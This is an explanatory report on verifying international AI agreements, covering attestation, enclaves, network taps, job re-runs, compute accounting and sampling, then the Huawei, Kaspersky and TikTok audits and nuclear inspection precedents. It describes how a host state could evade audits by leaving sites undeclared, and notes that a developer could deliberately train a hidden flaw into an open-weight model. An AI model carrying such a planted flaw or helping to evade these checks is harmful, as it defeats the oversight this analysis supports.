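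Hardware attestation is a way for a chip to report which program it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with the key. The auditor, who may be in another country, checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer and the auditor first read and approve the program that will run the model on the test questions. The developer then supplies the model and the auditor supplies the questions. Only the agreed result comes out, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions.

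A network tap records what passes through a data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting one on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes, while the developer stores the traffic itself. The auditor can later choose any hash and require the developer to produce the matching data for a confidential check.

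In this design, neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Glass splitters in the cables give the developer a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the developer can check that it contains only hashes. The device also needs random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so the result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random.

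An auditor can check whether a declared job happened as described by running it again. The developer supplies the program, data and settings to a separate group of computers that both sides trust, and the auditor compares the output with the logged one. An honest re-run may not match perfectly, because AI chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. Cankaya and colleagues report that the results can match exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. They also note that DeepSeek published software for this in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

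Compute accounting combines these checks to show how much of a site's computing power the developer's verified jobs leave unexplained:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − verified work − idle time and repairs

Suppose a site runs 20,000 chips for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. Verified jobs account for 13.7 million and idle time and repairs for 0.4 million, which leaves 0.3 million, or about 2 per cent, unexplained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a project large-scale if it uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would use about 2.9 million chip-hours, which this site's gap would take almost ten months to reach. At a site with 200,000 chips, a 2 per cent gap would reach that amount every month. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with measurement errors at large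 plutonium plants.

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total with sensors, such as power meters, so that the auditor does not have to accept the developer's figure. The sensors reveal little about the work itself, but their margin of error limits how small a gap the auditor can detect.

### The mutually verified data centre

Re-running jobs and testing secret models both need computers that neither side controls alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose that rival states build a data centre for this purpose, preferably in a neutral country. Both would inspect its hardware and guard it, and nothing would go in or out without the agreement of both. An audit would work as follows:

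1. The developer trains or runs its model in its own data centre, whose hardware both sides have inspected. Enclaves or network taps produce hashes of the work, and both sides keep copies.
2. The developer sends the model, data and code to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. The neutral data centre recalculates the hashes, which shows whether this is the same material that the developer used.
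4. The auditor's tests run on the material. The developer cannot see the secret parts of the tests, and the auditor cannot see the model.
5. Both sides receive the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the developer's material.

Harack and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which both sides lock a newly trained model with their own keys. The developer cannot use the model until the auditor releases its key, which gives the developer a strong reason to settle any doubts quickly.

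The neutral country would still be a host state that could cut the power or refuse visas. Harack and colleagues think it would gain little leverage, especially if several countries had such sites. They also suggest each side might reserve the right to wipe the machines if somebody attacked the building.

The proposal is also limited to checks that software can carry out, which rules out judgements about how the company is managed. Harack and colleagues say that the approach cannot by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This is a serious limitation in 2026, when AI agents do much of their work online.

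The table shows whom an auditor would still have to trust with each tool, and how ready it is.

| Tool | Whom the auditor must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Whoever writes the entries | The technique is mature |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and whoever guards the chip | Built into recent Nvidia AI chips; doubtful against a state with physical access |
| Secure enclave | The same, and the experts who reviewed the shared program | Available on the same chips, with the same doubt |
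| Network tap | Its own devices, and the guards who rule out other connections | Simulated; the main components exist |
| Re-running jobs | Whoever runs the checking computers and compiles the list of jobs | Works on closely matched hardware; the shared computers do not exist |
| Compute accounting | Whoever counts the chips, installs the sensors and lists the sites | Bookkeeping is possible now; adversarial use needs more research |
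| Mutually verified data centre | Its own inspectors, and to some extent the neutral state | None known to exist |

### What a random sample can prove

Re-running every job would take about as much computing power as the original work, so an auditor would re-run a random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the jobs on a list are false. The chance that one randomly chosen job is genuine is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them are all genuine is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

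P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the jobs are false and the auditor checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false job is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99^300). Checking 300 jobs works about as well on a list of 10 million as on a list of 100,000.

Rarer violations take more checks to find. If only 0.1 per cent of the jobs are false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an auditor would need 3,200 for a 96 per cent chance. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false job they check. If they recognise only half, the 95 per cent chance falls to 78 per cent.

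Above all, the formula assumes that the list is complete. Imagine that a developer ran 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 broke the rules, all at one site. If the auditor can sample from all 100,000, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. But if the host state decides which sites to declare and leaves that one out, the auditor gets a list of 99,000 honest jobs. Now f is zero, and so is the chance of finding a violation:

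P = 1 − (1 − 0)^300 = 0

Checking all 99,000 jobs would not help. The auditor could truthfully report finding no violations in a random sample, and the report would still be misleading. KPMG Huazhen ran the same risk by not checking its list of computer changes.

Compute accounting can expose a job missing from the log of a known site, because the chips there will have done more work than the log shows, but it cannot expose a site the auditor has never heard of. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located only 15 per cent in specific data centres. Epoch AI searched only for large, visible sites, so most of the unlocated chips are probably in ordinary use. The paper nevertheless concludes that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips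 have no known owner.

An auditor therefore needs a list of sites from a source other than the host state. Chipmakers' production and sales records are the best candidate, because few companies can make these chips. A buyer in the host state would then have to explain where each chip went. This works much better for new chips than for those already sold, though satellites and intelligence agencies could help find some of the latter.

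### Two ways to combine the checks

Baker and colleagues look for ways to verify the same rules independently. They divide the job into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs are genuine, confirming that they meet the rules, accounting for all work at known data centres, and finding hidden ones. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start with what states might want to verify, such as where the AI chips are, whether known data centres are running a large training job, and whether a model evaluation is authentic. For each, they ask which tools would help.

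| Layer in Baker and colleagues | Related proposals in Scher and Thiergart | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips that report their location; enclaves for model tests | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Secure processors beside the AI chips; limits on data flow between groups of chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
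| Power and other sensors | Compute accounting, with some jobs re-run | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | The same | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | The same | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intelligence as one source among others | Hard for third countries to check |

The hardware proposals overlap heavily, and both teams say that most of them need years of work or substantial research progress. The teams differ more on whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think these are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The more cautious view seems right if the developer is hiding something on the state's orders, because the staff are subject to the state's secrecy laws and officials may sit in on the interviews,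 as they did with Chinese accountants in 2022. Baker and colleagues do discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

Scher and Thiergart also stress that access can replace technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for new hardware. But Iran's treatment of the nuclear inspectors shows how quickly a state can end such access. A tap or sensor would also stop sending data if the state disconnected it, but everyone would know when that happened.

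Several layers help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Five of the six depend on equipment or people on the host state's territory. The sixth is national intelligence, which a host state cannot easily disable, but a foreign government that doubted an audit would have little reason to believe another country's spies instead. Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheating state would choose whichever of the four tasks was easiest to evade. Even five good ways of checking known sites would add little if nobody could find the hidden ones.

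### Trials so far

Nobody is known to have tried a full verification system on a working AI data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their network device in software, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They argue that existing network equipment already handles similar work at full speed, and they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The smallest useful trial would need one server running a model, one network device and one server for checking.

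Re-running has progressed further. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rinberg and colleagues with Qwen3-30B, an openly available, medium-sized Chinese model. By repeating the model's answers, the experimenters could verify all but about 0.5 per cent of the information that the answers could have carried, with one false alarm per 10,000 checks. But a large data centre produces so much text that Cankaya and colleagues still consider this remainder the biggest unsolved problem in their design. DeepSeek's software for exactly repeatable answers, built for a large commercial model, could shrink the remainder.

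Harack and colleagues point to a demonstration that the non-profit OpenMined published in December 2024. It used a secure enclave in a joint evaluation of an AI model, which is close to what an auditor would do. But they warn that Nvidia did not design the enclave feature in its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The feature is meant to protect a customer from a cloud company's staff or from hackers, whereas a host state could keep the machine in its own laboratory for months.

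*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They think states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that engineers might develop devices outside the AI chip in as little as several months. The two judgements are compatible, because Harack and colleagues are predicting what a large programme could achieve, and no government is known to have started one. An obvious first step would be to repeat the British–Norwegian exercise with a harmless AI model, with each side playing both host and inspector. Inspectors should also try to find out whether the host has altered the equipment,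 a step that Britain and Norway left out.

### Trust in the chips

Even a data centre that admits auditors runs on chips that come from elsewhere. Nvidia, the leading designer, is American. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten see this concentration as an advantage, because so few companies would need monitoring. The concentration also means that an auditor who relies on a chip's own reports depends on a company that is subject to one of these governments.

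An auditor cannot remove that dependence by inspecting the chip. Harack and colleagues explain that a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. Destroying one chip also doesn't prove that the next is identical. Inspectors could take apart a randomly chosen module of the British–Norwegian device because its parts were simple enough to understand. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single check during design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

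Nuclear engineers have run into the same problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an information barrier made from analogue circuits, partly because inspectors cannot fully examine modern digital chips. In the experiment, the device distinguished a depleted uranium fake from highly enriched uranium without revealing other details of the material.

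On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that building in such controls would create a weakness that hackers could exploit.

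The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. It also had a possible commercial motive, because Washington had just allowed H20 sales to resume and China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the concern had some basis, since the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that May, would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Nvidia's denial may well be true, and the company would lose a great deal if it were false, but a Chinese engineer has no practical way to confirm it by examining the finished chip. An American auditor in a Chinese data centre that used Huawei's AI chips would be in the same position.

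The dispute complicates proposals to build verification into chips. A chip that reports its location or what program it is running to a foreign auditor does much the same thing as the tracking China objected to. Harack and colleagues expect it would be extremely hard to prove that such a feature had no second, covert purpose. A state might accept it only if its own engineers had helped design the chip and watched the factory make it. But chip makers would probably refuse, because their designs and methods are valuable secrets.

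Putting the trusted parts outside the AI chip is easier. A device that only copies and hashes traffic does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could build it together in an older factory, or use circuits simple enough to inspect afterwards. Harack and colleagues also suggest that the auditor, the developer and perhaps a third party could each install their own device, and that a mismatch between the devices' hashes would alert everyone. Each side would then rely mainly on its own supplier.

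The AI chips would still come from the same few countries, but the auditor would no longer need to trust the chips' reports. Taps would record what went into and came out of the chips, and the auditor could re-run a sample. The re-runs might need the same type of AI chip, but Cankaya and colleagues argue that the auditor would not have to trust those chips either, because similar taps could control what information left the checking computers. The auditor would still have to ensure that no connection bypassed the taps, which would require guards, cameras and inspectors in the host state's buildings.

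## Whether a rival state accepts the result: Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok

Even if the inspectors are independent and the machines can be trusted, an audit only helps if the state relying on it acts on the result. Huawei (a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment), Kaspersky (a Russian antivirus company) and TikTok (a video app with a Chinese parent company) each offered outside reviews of their products to reassure a foreign government. But Britain eventually ordered Huawei's equipment removed from its 5G networks, and the United States banned Kaspersky's software and forced a sale of TikTok's American business.

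### Huawei: ten years of inspection

In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, funded it and employed its staff, who searched the company's products for security flaws. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the centre but set up an Oversight Board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the Board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

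*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes how the centre worked. All permanent staff, 39 people at the end of 2019, needed the level of security clearance that intelligence officers hold. The NCSC approved the centre's yearly programme. The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but it could delay telling Huawei about a flaw of national significance, and did so in 2019.

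The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre was free of influence from Huawei's headquarters. For 2019 it found only small lapses. Huawei received three reports on minor flaws before the NCSC or the phone companies did, and was late with 8 of the 57 items the centre requested. Ernst & Young did not assess the quality of the technical work or who could get into the building and its computers.

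The centre's record suggests that an auditor can be tough on the company that pays it if someone else approves the work and vets the staff. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the Board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. Two years later, in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, it could give "only limited assurance" of this, and it repeated that judgement in its next two reports.

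"Limited assurance" meant that the Board could not promise that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The Board based this judgement on Huawei's engineering. In 2019 the centre evaluated 42 products and found many basic faults, including default passwords and weak encryption. After the centre found serious flaws in broadband equipment, Huawei patched them but added a command that could switch off other protections. The NCSC did not think that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Li and Soo reported the same conclusion from the previous year's findings.

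The centre also struggled to confirm that the source code it inspected matched the software on Huawei's equipment. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the binary code that runs on the equipment. An inspector who reads the source code learns little about the equipment unless that code produced the binary. The centre therefore tried to rebuild the binary from the source and compare it with the one Huawei shipped, a test called binary equivalence.

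The centre's first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's staff had sent only part of the source code. It appears to have received the full code only from 2017. By the end of 2019 it had matched eight product builds, but each match was a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep doing this. Four phone companies were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each version. An AI auditor would have the same problem with a developer that runs several builds of a model.

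### Why Britain removed the equipment

In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the British government decided to let Huawei stay in 5G networks, but barred it from the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest, mainly masts and antennas, at 35 per cent. On 14 July it reversed that decision, banning phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and requiring them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

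In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the listed organisations. In May 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei using American technology. The NCSC concluded that this would force Huawei to switch to components whose security Britain could not vouch for.

In late 2019, the evaluation centre had already begun to receive products in which Huawei had replaced American parts. It expected evaluating the new hardware to take so much more work that Britain might have to use fewer Huawei products. Because the centre was part of Huawei, the sanctions also applied to it and delayed its purchases of testing equipment.

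The Board had no input into either decision. The chip rule was the main new technical fact between January and July, so it probably explains the timing. But political events also pushed the government towards the July decision. In March a rebellion by Conservative MPs cut the government's majority to 24 in a vote on Huawei, and at the end of June China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. An outsider cannot tell whether the chip rule alone would have been enough to change the government's position.

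An audit of Huawei could not have predicted the order from Washington that led the company to change its equipment. Britain had worried for a decade that such an order might come from Beijing.

### Kaspersky: opening the code and losing the market

Antivirus software has access to almost everything on a computer and receives frequent updates from its maker. In 2017 the American government told its agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and newspapers reported that Russian intelligence had used the software to look for American secrets. Kaspersky denied helping any government. It confirmed that its software had copied secret American hacking tools from a home computer in 2014, but said the software had flagged them as a virus and the company had deleted them.

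Kaspersky responded by paying for its own transparency programme. It moved the storage and processing of threat data from North America, Europe and other regions to Switzerland. It opened centres where governments and business customers could read its source code and check that the code produced the program on sale. A large accounting firm examined how it developed and released its virus updates, and an Austrian body certified its data security. No reviewer is known to have found a backdoor.

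In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) attributes the danger to Russia's legal power over the company, not to how well the software caught viruses. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security service, the FSB, and the company had not disputed this. Storing the data in Switzerland did not solve the problem, because employees in Russia could still reach the systems and Kaspersky's leaders could change its internal data rules at any time.

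A clean review of the source code would not have been enough either. The department pointed out that Kaspersky could do harm without adding malicious code. It could withhold a virus update from chosen customers, or tell Russian hackers which computers were running software with a known weakness, and an auditor reading the code would not detect this.

The US Commerce Department barred new sales of Kaspersky software from 20 July 2024 and updates from 29 September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* calls the ban the "first of its kind". International Trade Insights reports that Kaspersky began closing its American business on the day the sales ban took effect. The company said that the department had based its decision on geopolitics and theoretical concerns, despite Kaspersky's offer to let a trusted third party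 verify its products. The department put its detailed answers to Kaspersky's proposals in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge how seriously it considered them.

### TikTok: Oracle as inspector

TikTok's plan went further than Huawei's or Kaspersky's. Its parent company, ByteDance, has large operations in China, and American officials feared that Beijing could obtain data on 170 million American users or influence what they watched. In August 2022, after long negotiations, TikTok submitted a final draft of a security agreement. Fortune (2024) puts the cost of the plan, known as Project Texas, at $1.5 billion.

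Under a draft agreement with the American government, TikTok would have run its American service through a new subsidiary, whose directors and key managers would have needed the government's approval. Oracle, an American software company, would have stored the users' data, kept the source code on its own servers and reviewed every change before it reached the app in the United States. Oracle and other auditors and monitors would have checked whether the subsidiary was keeping to the agreement, with Oracle reporting to the government. TikTok would presumably have paid Oracle, since the draft listed failure to pay it among the violations that could lead to a shutdown. The government never signed the agreement, but TikTok put parts of the plan into effect anyway.

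In a 2024 court declaration for the U.S. government, David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, explained why the government refused. One reason was the size of TikTok's source code, which ByteDance had said ran to 2 billion lines, about 40 times as many as Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take three years even if ByteDance stopped changing it, which works out to about 1.8 million lines a day.

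Newman also argued that the risk would remain even if Oracle checked every line of code. TikTok's staff can push a video to more viewers, a practice called "heating", and users cannot tell when this has happened. Companies do this for ordinary commercial reasons, but an employee could also do it on Beijing's instructions. Under the agreement, some data would also still go to China for engineering work, and a monitor could see it leave without knowing how ByteDance would use it.

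The government also doubted ByteDance's good faith. Newman cited a report in *Forbes* that ByteDance had fired four internal auditors for improperly tracking journalists' locations through their IP addresses. He argued that fines would not deter a company acting for a foreign state, because it might put national objectives ahead of profit.

The U.S. government had no direct evidence that the harms it feared from TikTok had occurred in the United States. The Express Tribune reported that the government admitted it had no information that China had obtained American users' data. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit noted that the government also lacked specific intelligence that China was making TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The government did have evidence that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands.

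In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. A federal appeals court upheld the law, reasoning that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize". It added that it would reach the same result even if it settled every supposed factual dispute in TikTok's favour, because the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The Supreme Court also upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), accepting as reasonable the inference that China might demand TikTok's user data even if it had not yet done so. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that such judgements require "large elements of prophecy", a phrase he borrowed from an older source.

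The dispute ended with new owners for TikTok's American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent, according to the investors' January 2026 announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, just under the law's 20 per cent threshold for foreign control. Oracle hosts the data and the recommendation algorithm and helps to review the source code, much as under Project Texas. Fortune (2026) identifies ownership as the key difference between the two arrangements.

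Oracle now reviews the code of TikTok's US business, which it partly owns and on whose board one of its executives sits. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company it audits. The arrangement may satisfy Washington, which wanted control out of Chinese hands, but another government would have less reason to treat Oracle's reviews as independent.

### The three reviews compared

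| | Huawei | Kaspersky | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who staffed the review | Huawei employees with high British security clearance | Experts from governments and customers; an accounting firm; a certification body | Oracle, with other monitors planned |
| Who paid | Huawei | Kaspersky, for its centres and audits | TikTok, by the terms of the draft |
| What they inspected | Source code, finished products and phone companies' networks | Source code, the update process and data security | Source code and data access |
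| What they found | Many basic flaws; the NCSC saw no sign of state interference | No backdoor that anyone has made public | No published result; officials thought a complete review impossible |
| What the relying state did | Used the equipment for years under supervision, then ordered it out of 5G networks | Banned sales and updates | Rejected the plan and required a sale |

Of the three companies, Huawei had the worst published findings about its products, yet its review kept it in the market longest. For most of that time, Britain was asking how good the equipment was and how to manage its faults, which the centre could answer, whereas the American government was asking what Russia or China might later make a company do.

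### The product today and an order tomorrow

An audit can establish whether a program contains a backdoor, whether the version on sale matches the one the auditor read, and who can see the data. These findings describe the product at the time of the audit. Whether a government will order the company to change or misuse the product next year depends on that country's laws, its leaders and its relations with the state relying on the audit, which an auditor cannot learn from the code.

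A state can change its mind about accepting an audit's result even when the product stays the same. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software, warning that Russia could force the company to take part in an attack. Kaspersky's earlier audits were as accurate as before, but the German government had more reason to fear what Moscow might order.

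Continuous auditing solves part of the problem, because an auditor who examines every update before release, as Oracle was supposed to, might find a backdoor that a government had ordered the company to insert. This doesn't work when the government orders the company to misuse a normal function, such as by manually promoting a video or holding back a virus update. Newman contrasted TikTok with agreements that officials had accepted, such as those that let only vetted people into a building. Guards, cameras and logbooks can show whether a company is obeying that kind of rule.

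Whether a rival state accepts an AI audit depends on who controls the copy of the model in use. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can see the questions, replace the model or cut off a customer, and its government may be able to force it to do any of these. In June 2026, for example, an American order made Anthropic withdraw its newest models. A European hospital could not have learned from even a flawless audit of Fable 5 that it was about to lose access.

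Once a user has downloaded an open-weight model, neither the developer nor its government can alter that copy. An audit of the copy therefore stays relevant for as long as the user keeps it, although testers could still miss a flaw that the developer deliberately trained into it. Just Security acknowledges that running a Chinese model on American hardware also stops data flowing to China. The developer's future decisions matter again if the user adopts a new version, and they can also matter under the licence. Under the terms of Kimi K3, companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

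### Whether any audit could have changed the decision

Critics argue that governments made these decisions for reasons of trade or politics, so no audit could have changed them. TikTok's lawyers accused the US government of political demagoguery, according to Fortune (2024). In a letter quoted by Axios (2024), they complained that officials had backed away from the talks in August 2022 "for reasons that have never been explained". Vince Cable, Britain's business secretary until 2015, later said that Britain had banned Huawei because the Americans told it to. President Trump also took credit for persuading countries to drop the company.

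The critics' best evidence is the delay in enforcing the TikTok law. The law took effect in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while he looked for a buyer, and the app kept running for a year under the ownership that Congress had judged too dangerous. Officials who thought the threat urgent would hardly have waited that long. The delay shows that the president was willing to accept the risk for the sake of other goals, though it does not show that the threat was invented.

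Other facts are harder to explain as protectionism. According to Newman, officials kept sending TikTok questions and requests after August 2022. Both parties backed the TikTok law, which passed the House by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18. Britain had no large maker of mobile network equipment to protect from Huawei, and ministers expected that removing Huawei's equipment would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The Kaspersky ban still let the company sell training and threat reports, which involve no access to customers' computers. That exemption fits the department's stated worry better than it fits a plan to drive out a competitor.

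As critics argue, a better audit would not have saved Kaspersky or TikTok. But this does not prove that the governments were insincere, because a government that truly feared future orders from Moscow or Beijing would also have set the audit aside. A better test of sincerity is whether a government treats companies in the same legal position alike. TikTok argued that other companies with operations in China also collect Americans' data. The D.C. Circuit answered that TikTok had not named a comparable platform with equivalent ties to China, and that Congress could deal with the most pressing case first. This is legally sound, but it leaves governments a lot of room to choose targets for reasons other than security.

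China uses similar powers but explains its decisions less. In May 2023, after a security review, its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. The regulator said the products posed serious risks but published no technical evidence, so Micron had nothing specific to rebut or fix. Huawei had at least received a list of faults from the British centre.

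American officials are now deciding how to treat Chinese AI models. An essay in Just Security describes two ways to restrict them under the powers the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky. The department could name particular developers because of their ties to Chinese security services, or write a rule for a whole category of models and use published test results to decide which to restrict. The essay argues that published evidence would make restrictions more credible to allies. If restrictions depend on test results, a Chinese developer also has a reason to let auditors in. If it expects a ban because of its nationality, it has little reason to open its code, since Kaspersky did so and still lost the American market.

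## Inspection arrangements that rival states could share

The reviews of Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok depended on promises by the companies. Their home governments took no part and promised nothing about the orders they might give later. Rival states can instead agree on inspections with each other, as they have for nuclear material, missiles and aircraft. They can inspect each other, set up an agency above them both, or meet in a neutral country. They can also let each country inspect its own companies and check only that it does so properly.

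### Rivals that inspect each other

An inspector who works for a rival state has little reason to be lenient. A Chinese reader would doubt an American auditor's report on an American developer because the auditor might favour their own country, but national bias makes a rival's inspector more suspicious. The state relying on the inspection also hears the result from its own people.

Argentina and Brazil have shared a nuclear inspection agency for more than thirty years. In the 1980s both had built uranium enrichment plants in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their presidents toured each other's plants in 1987 and 1988, and in 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Most of the roughly one hundred inspectors have regular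 jobs in their own country's nuclear bodies and answer only to ABACC during a mission. Each government proposes names, a commission with two members from each country approves the list, and the governments split the cost equally.

If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it, and must notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Neither country is known to have suspended or ended it.

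Two countries that inspect only each other could agree to ignore each other's violations. To address this, Argentina and Brazil signed a further agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, so its inspectors work alongside those of ABACC, the two countries' joint agency. Governments outside the region were willing to rely on this arrangement. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, accepted it as a substitute for the Additional Protocol when its members sell enrichment technology.

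The arrangement has also accommodated trade secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see all of its centrifuges at Resende, saying they contained its own valuable technology. After some months the two sides agreed that inspectors would get a partial view and could supplement it by measuring what went in and came out.

The United States and Russia were much more hostile to each other, and their inspections ended badly. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A team of up to ten people gave at least 32 hours' notice and named the base only after landing. At a missile base, the team chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design. If a tenth of the missiles carried more warheads than Russia had declared, one inspection had a 10 per cent chance of finding one. Ten inspections, the most that the treaty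 allowed at such bases in a year, had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10).

Each government chose and paid its own inspectors, and could object to the other's only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal record or an earlier expulsion. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling while the Americans could come freely. Washington denied this. Six months later Russia suspended the treaty because of American support for Ukraine, and the United States then cancelled the Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty has since expired. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that President Trump wants a new one that includes China.

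A reciprocal right to inspect discourages states from refusing inspections only while both sides still want to inspect each other. The rules on objecting to individual inspectors were stricter than the IAEA's, but Russia never had to use them because it could refuse all American inspectors at once.

For AI, Washington would have to admit Chinese officials to an American developer's offices, and Beijing would have to admit Americans to a Chinese developer's. The exchange would be less even than in either precedent. Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programmes of similar standing, and the Russians and Americans could cover sensitive equipment during inspections. American AI developers keep their best models closed, while several Chinese ones publish their weights, so a Chinese team would probably learn more at OpenAI than an American team would at DeepSeek.

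### An agency above both governments

An international agency can employ people from many countries, keep its expertise when two members quarrel, and report to states that have no inspectors of their own. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is an example of how much power governments will give such an agency when they trust each other. Since 1958 the European Commission has recruited and paid the inspectors who check civil nuclear material in the member states. It must consult a government only before an inspector's first assignment there. If somebody blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order. It can also punish companies, and in 1990 it put a German fuel maker under outside administration for four months.

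Countries outside Euratom did not think its inspections were enough. During the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members would be inspecting themselves. The members did not want a second set of inspectors in their plants. Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed an inspection agreement in 1973, which took effect in 1977. For years afterwards, inspectors from both bodies visited the same plants and disagreed about whether the IAEA should take its own measurements or watch Euratom take them. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to share the work. Allies that set up an AI agency among themselves should expect the same objection from Beijing.

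*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the testing institutes' international network, which China has not joined. Its members would run their first tests of frontier models, agree on safeguards at the regular AI summits, monitor whether countries keep to them, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Agreements with adversaries would come late in this process.

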